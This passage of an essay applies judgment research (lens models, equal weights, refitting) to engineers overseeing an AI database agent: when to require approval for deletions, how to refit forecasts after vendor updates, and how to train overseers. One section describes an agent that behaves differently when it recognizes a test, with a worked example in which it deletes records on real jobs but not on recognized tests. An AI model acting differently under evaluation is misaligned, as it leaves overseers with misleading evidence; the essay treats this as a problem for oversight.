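An override toward caution also tends to prevent the firm from learning whether the override was right, because the engineer will refuse the deletion when the agent asks for approval. Angelova and colleagues had the same problem with defendants whom judges had detained, and they estimated the missing outcomes using the fact that courts had assigned cases to strict and lenient judges almost at random. The firm can more easily count the deletions that the agent requested, or run the same job several times on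 a copy of the database with nobody watching.

### When the vendor updates the agent

In the two-cue example, the agent failed mostly on jobs with many unchecked steps. Suppose the vendor releases a version that checks more of its own work, and nobody at the firm changes anything. The true weight for human difficulty rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the true weight for unchecked steps falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

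| Predictor | Achievement before the update | Achievement after the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer (C = 0) | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Model of the engineer | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Equal weights | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Unchecked steps alone | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Regression fitted before the update | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Regression fitted again after the update | – | 0.58 |

The best formula has become almost the worst, since its achievement is now

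(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.71 = 0.37

The engineer now predicts better than the formula without having learned anything, because the agent has started to fail on the kind of job she always expected it to fail on. Equal weights predict as well as before, but only because the two true weights still add up to 0.8. If the update had made one of them negative, equal weights would have predicted worse too.

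People have long objected that formulas are rigid while a person notices when things change. Dawes and colleagues answer that one can refit a formula to new outcomes, whereas clinicians seldom get systematic feedback at all. This is a good answer if somebody actually does the refitting. AI makes it easier than it was in Meehl's day, because the firm can give a new agent last year's jobs before trusting it with tonight's. A reasonable rule for re-estimation would be:

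1. Before using a new version, run it on 50 stored jobs. Code again any cue that depends on the agent, such as the number of unchecked steps.
2. Compare the average failure rate with the old one and correct the formula's forecasts for any difference.
3. Calculate the old formula's achievement on the new outcomes. If it was 0.71 before, chance alone will rarely take it below 0.53 on 50 jobs, so keep the weights if it stays above that.
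4. If it falls below, use equal weights, after checking each sign against the new outcomes.
5. Fit new weights once there are 15 to 20 jobs per cue from the new version. With two cues, the 50 jobs are already enough.

In the example, step 3 would catch the change more than nine times in ten. Dawes and colleagues also describe a regression that shows which weights have changed:

Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + D(c₀ + c₁X₁ + c₂X₂)

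D is 0 for jobs before the update and 1 for jobs after it, so each c is the change in a weight. The true changes are +0.4 for human difficulty and −0.4 for unchecked steps. With 100 old jobs and 50 new ones, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.14, so we would probably detect both changes.

When the new jobs are too few for a stable fit, the firm can set the weights partway between the old and new estimates. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1980 analysis by Donald Rubin of how well college grades and an admissions test predicted performance at 82 law schools. He moved each school's weights partway toward the average for all schools. The adjusted weights generally predicted better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the average weights. Law schools probably resemble one another more than two versions of an agent do, so the firm should lean toward the new estimates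 sooner than Rubin would have.

### Rare damage

Achievement, the measure of success so far, is the wrong target when the worst behavior is rare. Suppose that over 1,000 jobs the agent stalls 50 times, at a cost of $1,000 each, and twice wipes a whole table, at a cost of $100,000 each. A formula flags 100 jobs and catches 40 of the stalls but neither of the wiped tables, which saves $40,000. The engineer also flags 100 jobs and would score worse than the formula on almost any average measure, because she catches only 20 stalls. But she also catches one of the wiped tables, so she saves $120,000.

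The firm can't solve this by fitting a formula to records of wiped tables. If approvals cost $500 a night, they are worthwhile whenever the chance of losing a table exceeds 0.5 percent. After a hundred jobs without such a loss, the true rate could still be 3 percent, and the firm would need about 600 to rule out a rate above 0.5 percent. It is safer to make this decision without relying on a forecast. The firm can withhold the agent's permission to delete tables, or always require approval for that action, and use the formula for everything else.

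### When the model recognizes a test

A formula fitted to tests can also fail in use because the agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card (its safety testing report) for GPT-6.2 Astra, which described more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. Those signs don't show how much its behavior changed as a result, but they are a reason to doubt that cue validities from tests will hold elsewhere.

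Besides making forecasts too low, tests that an agent recognizes can reverse the apparent effect of a cue. Suppose an agent deletes records on 40 percent of hard jobs and 20 percent of easy ones when it believes the job is real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes three in four hard test jobs because they look artificial, but none of the easy ones, the tests will show deletions on 10 percent of hard jobs and 20 percent of easy ones. Difficulty would then appear to make deletion less likely. Even an equal-weight formula would be wrong, because someone would have used the tests to choose the sign for difficulty.

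This could also make the reruns on a copy of the database unreliable, and the firm needs those reruns for its override log and for testing updates. The copy should look as much like the real database as possible. The firm can then compare the deletion rate on the copy with the rate on live jobs of the same kind that ran without approvals. If the rate is clearly lower on the copy, the live jobs are better evidence.

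### Training overseers

It matters whether training helps, because people still have to rate the cues and spot broken-leg cases, and many firms will have no formula. The best evidence comes from the lens model studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, most of which used artificial tasks. They measured improvement in matching times consistency (G × R_s), the part of achievement that depends on the judge. The table shows averages for tasks in which people practiced over several blocks of trials.

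| What people received during practice | Level before practice | Improvement | Number of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 0.49 | 0.28 | 10 |
| The outcomes of their judgments | 0.53 | 0.17 | 92 |
| Their own cue weights | 0.48 | 0.25 | 25 |
| The true relations between cues and outcome | 0.35 | 0.35 | 19 |

People who learned the true relations improved most, but they also started lowest and had the most room to improve. After adjusting for starting level and other differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth still found a benefit of about 0.1 from knowing the true relations, but none from feedback on outcomes or on people's own weights. No kind of feedback made a significant difference to achievement itself after these adjustments. The case for teaching overseers the true relations is therefore moderate.

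Outcomes didn't help, which is a little surprising, but a single outcome is very weak evidence about a cue when the agent succeeds on some risky jobs and fails on some safe ones. The override log is therefore mainly useful for deciding which reasons and overseers to trust. The firm shouldn't expect the engineer to improve just by reading her scores.

Hiring experts may not solve the problem either. Matching averaged 0.68 in tasks with experts and 0.83 in tasks with novices, but the experts had harder tasks. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for task difficulty, experts were more consistent than novices but matched the cues no better, and their achievement was no higher. Residual agreement averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, so the experts may have known things that the researchers' models left out. An override log could put such knowledge to use.

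There is little direct evidence on teaching people where AI systems fail. Many of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants still divided problems badly between a person and an AI after plenty of practice, but nobody had told them how often the AI solved the easy problems and the hard ones. Researchers could test whether this information helps by giving it to half of a group of overseers, then comparing both halves on new cases.

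One page could show the engineer the true relations between the cues and the agent's failures. It could list the failure rate for jobs with few, some and many unchecked steps, and show that jobs people find hard failed only slightly more often than the rest. If she adopted those weights and stayed as consistent as she is now, her achievement would rise from 0.28 to 0.54. If she still followed the page after the vendor's update, her achievement would fall back to 0.28, below the 0.44 of a colleague who had never read it. So the firm has to reissue the page whenever it refits the formula.
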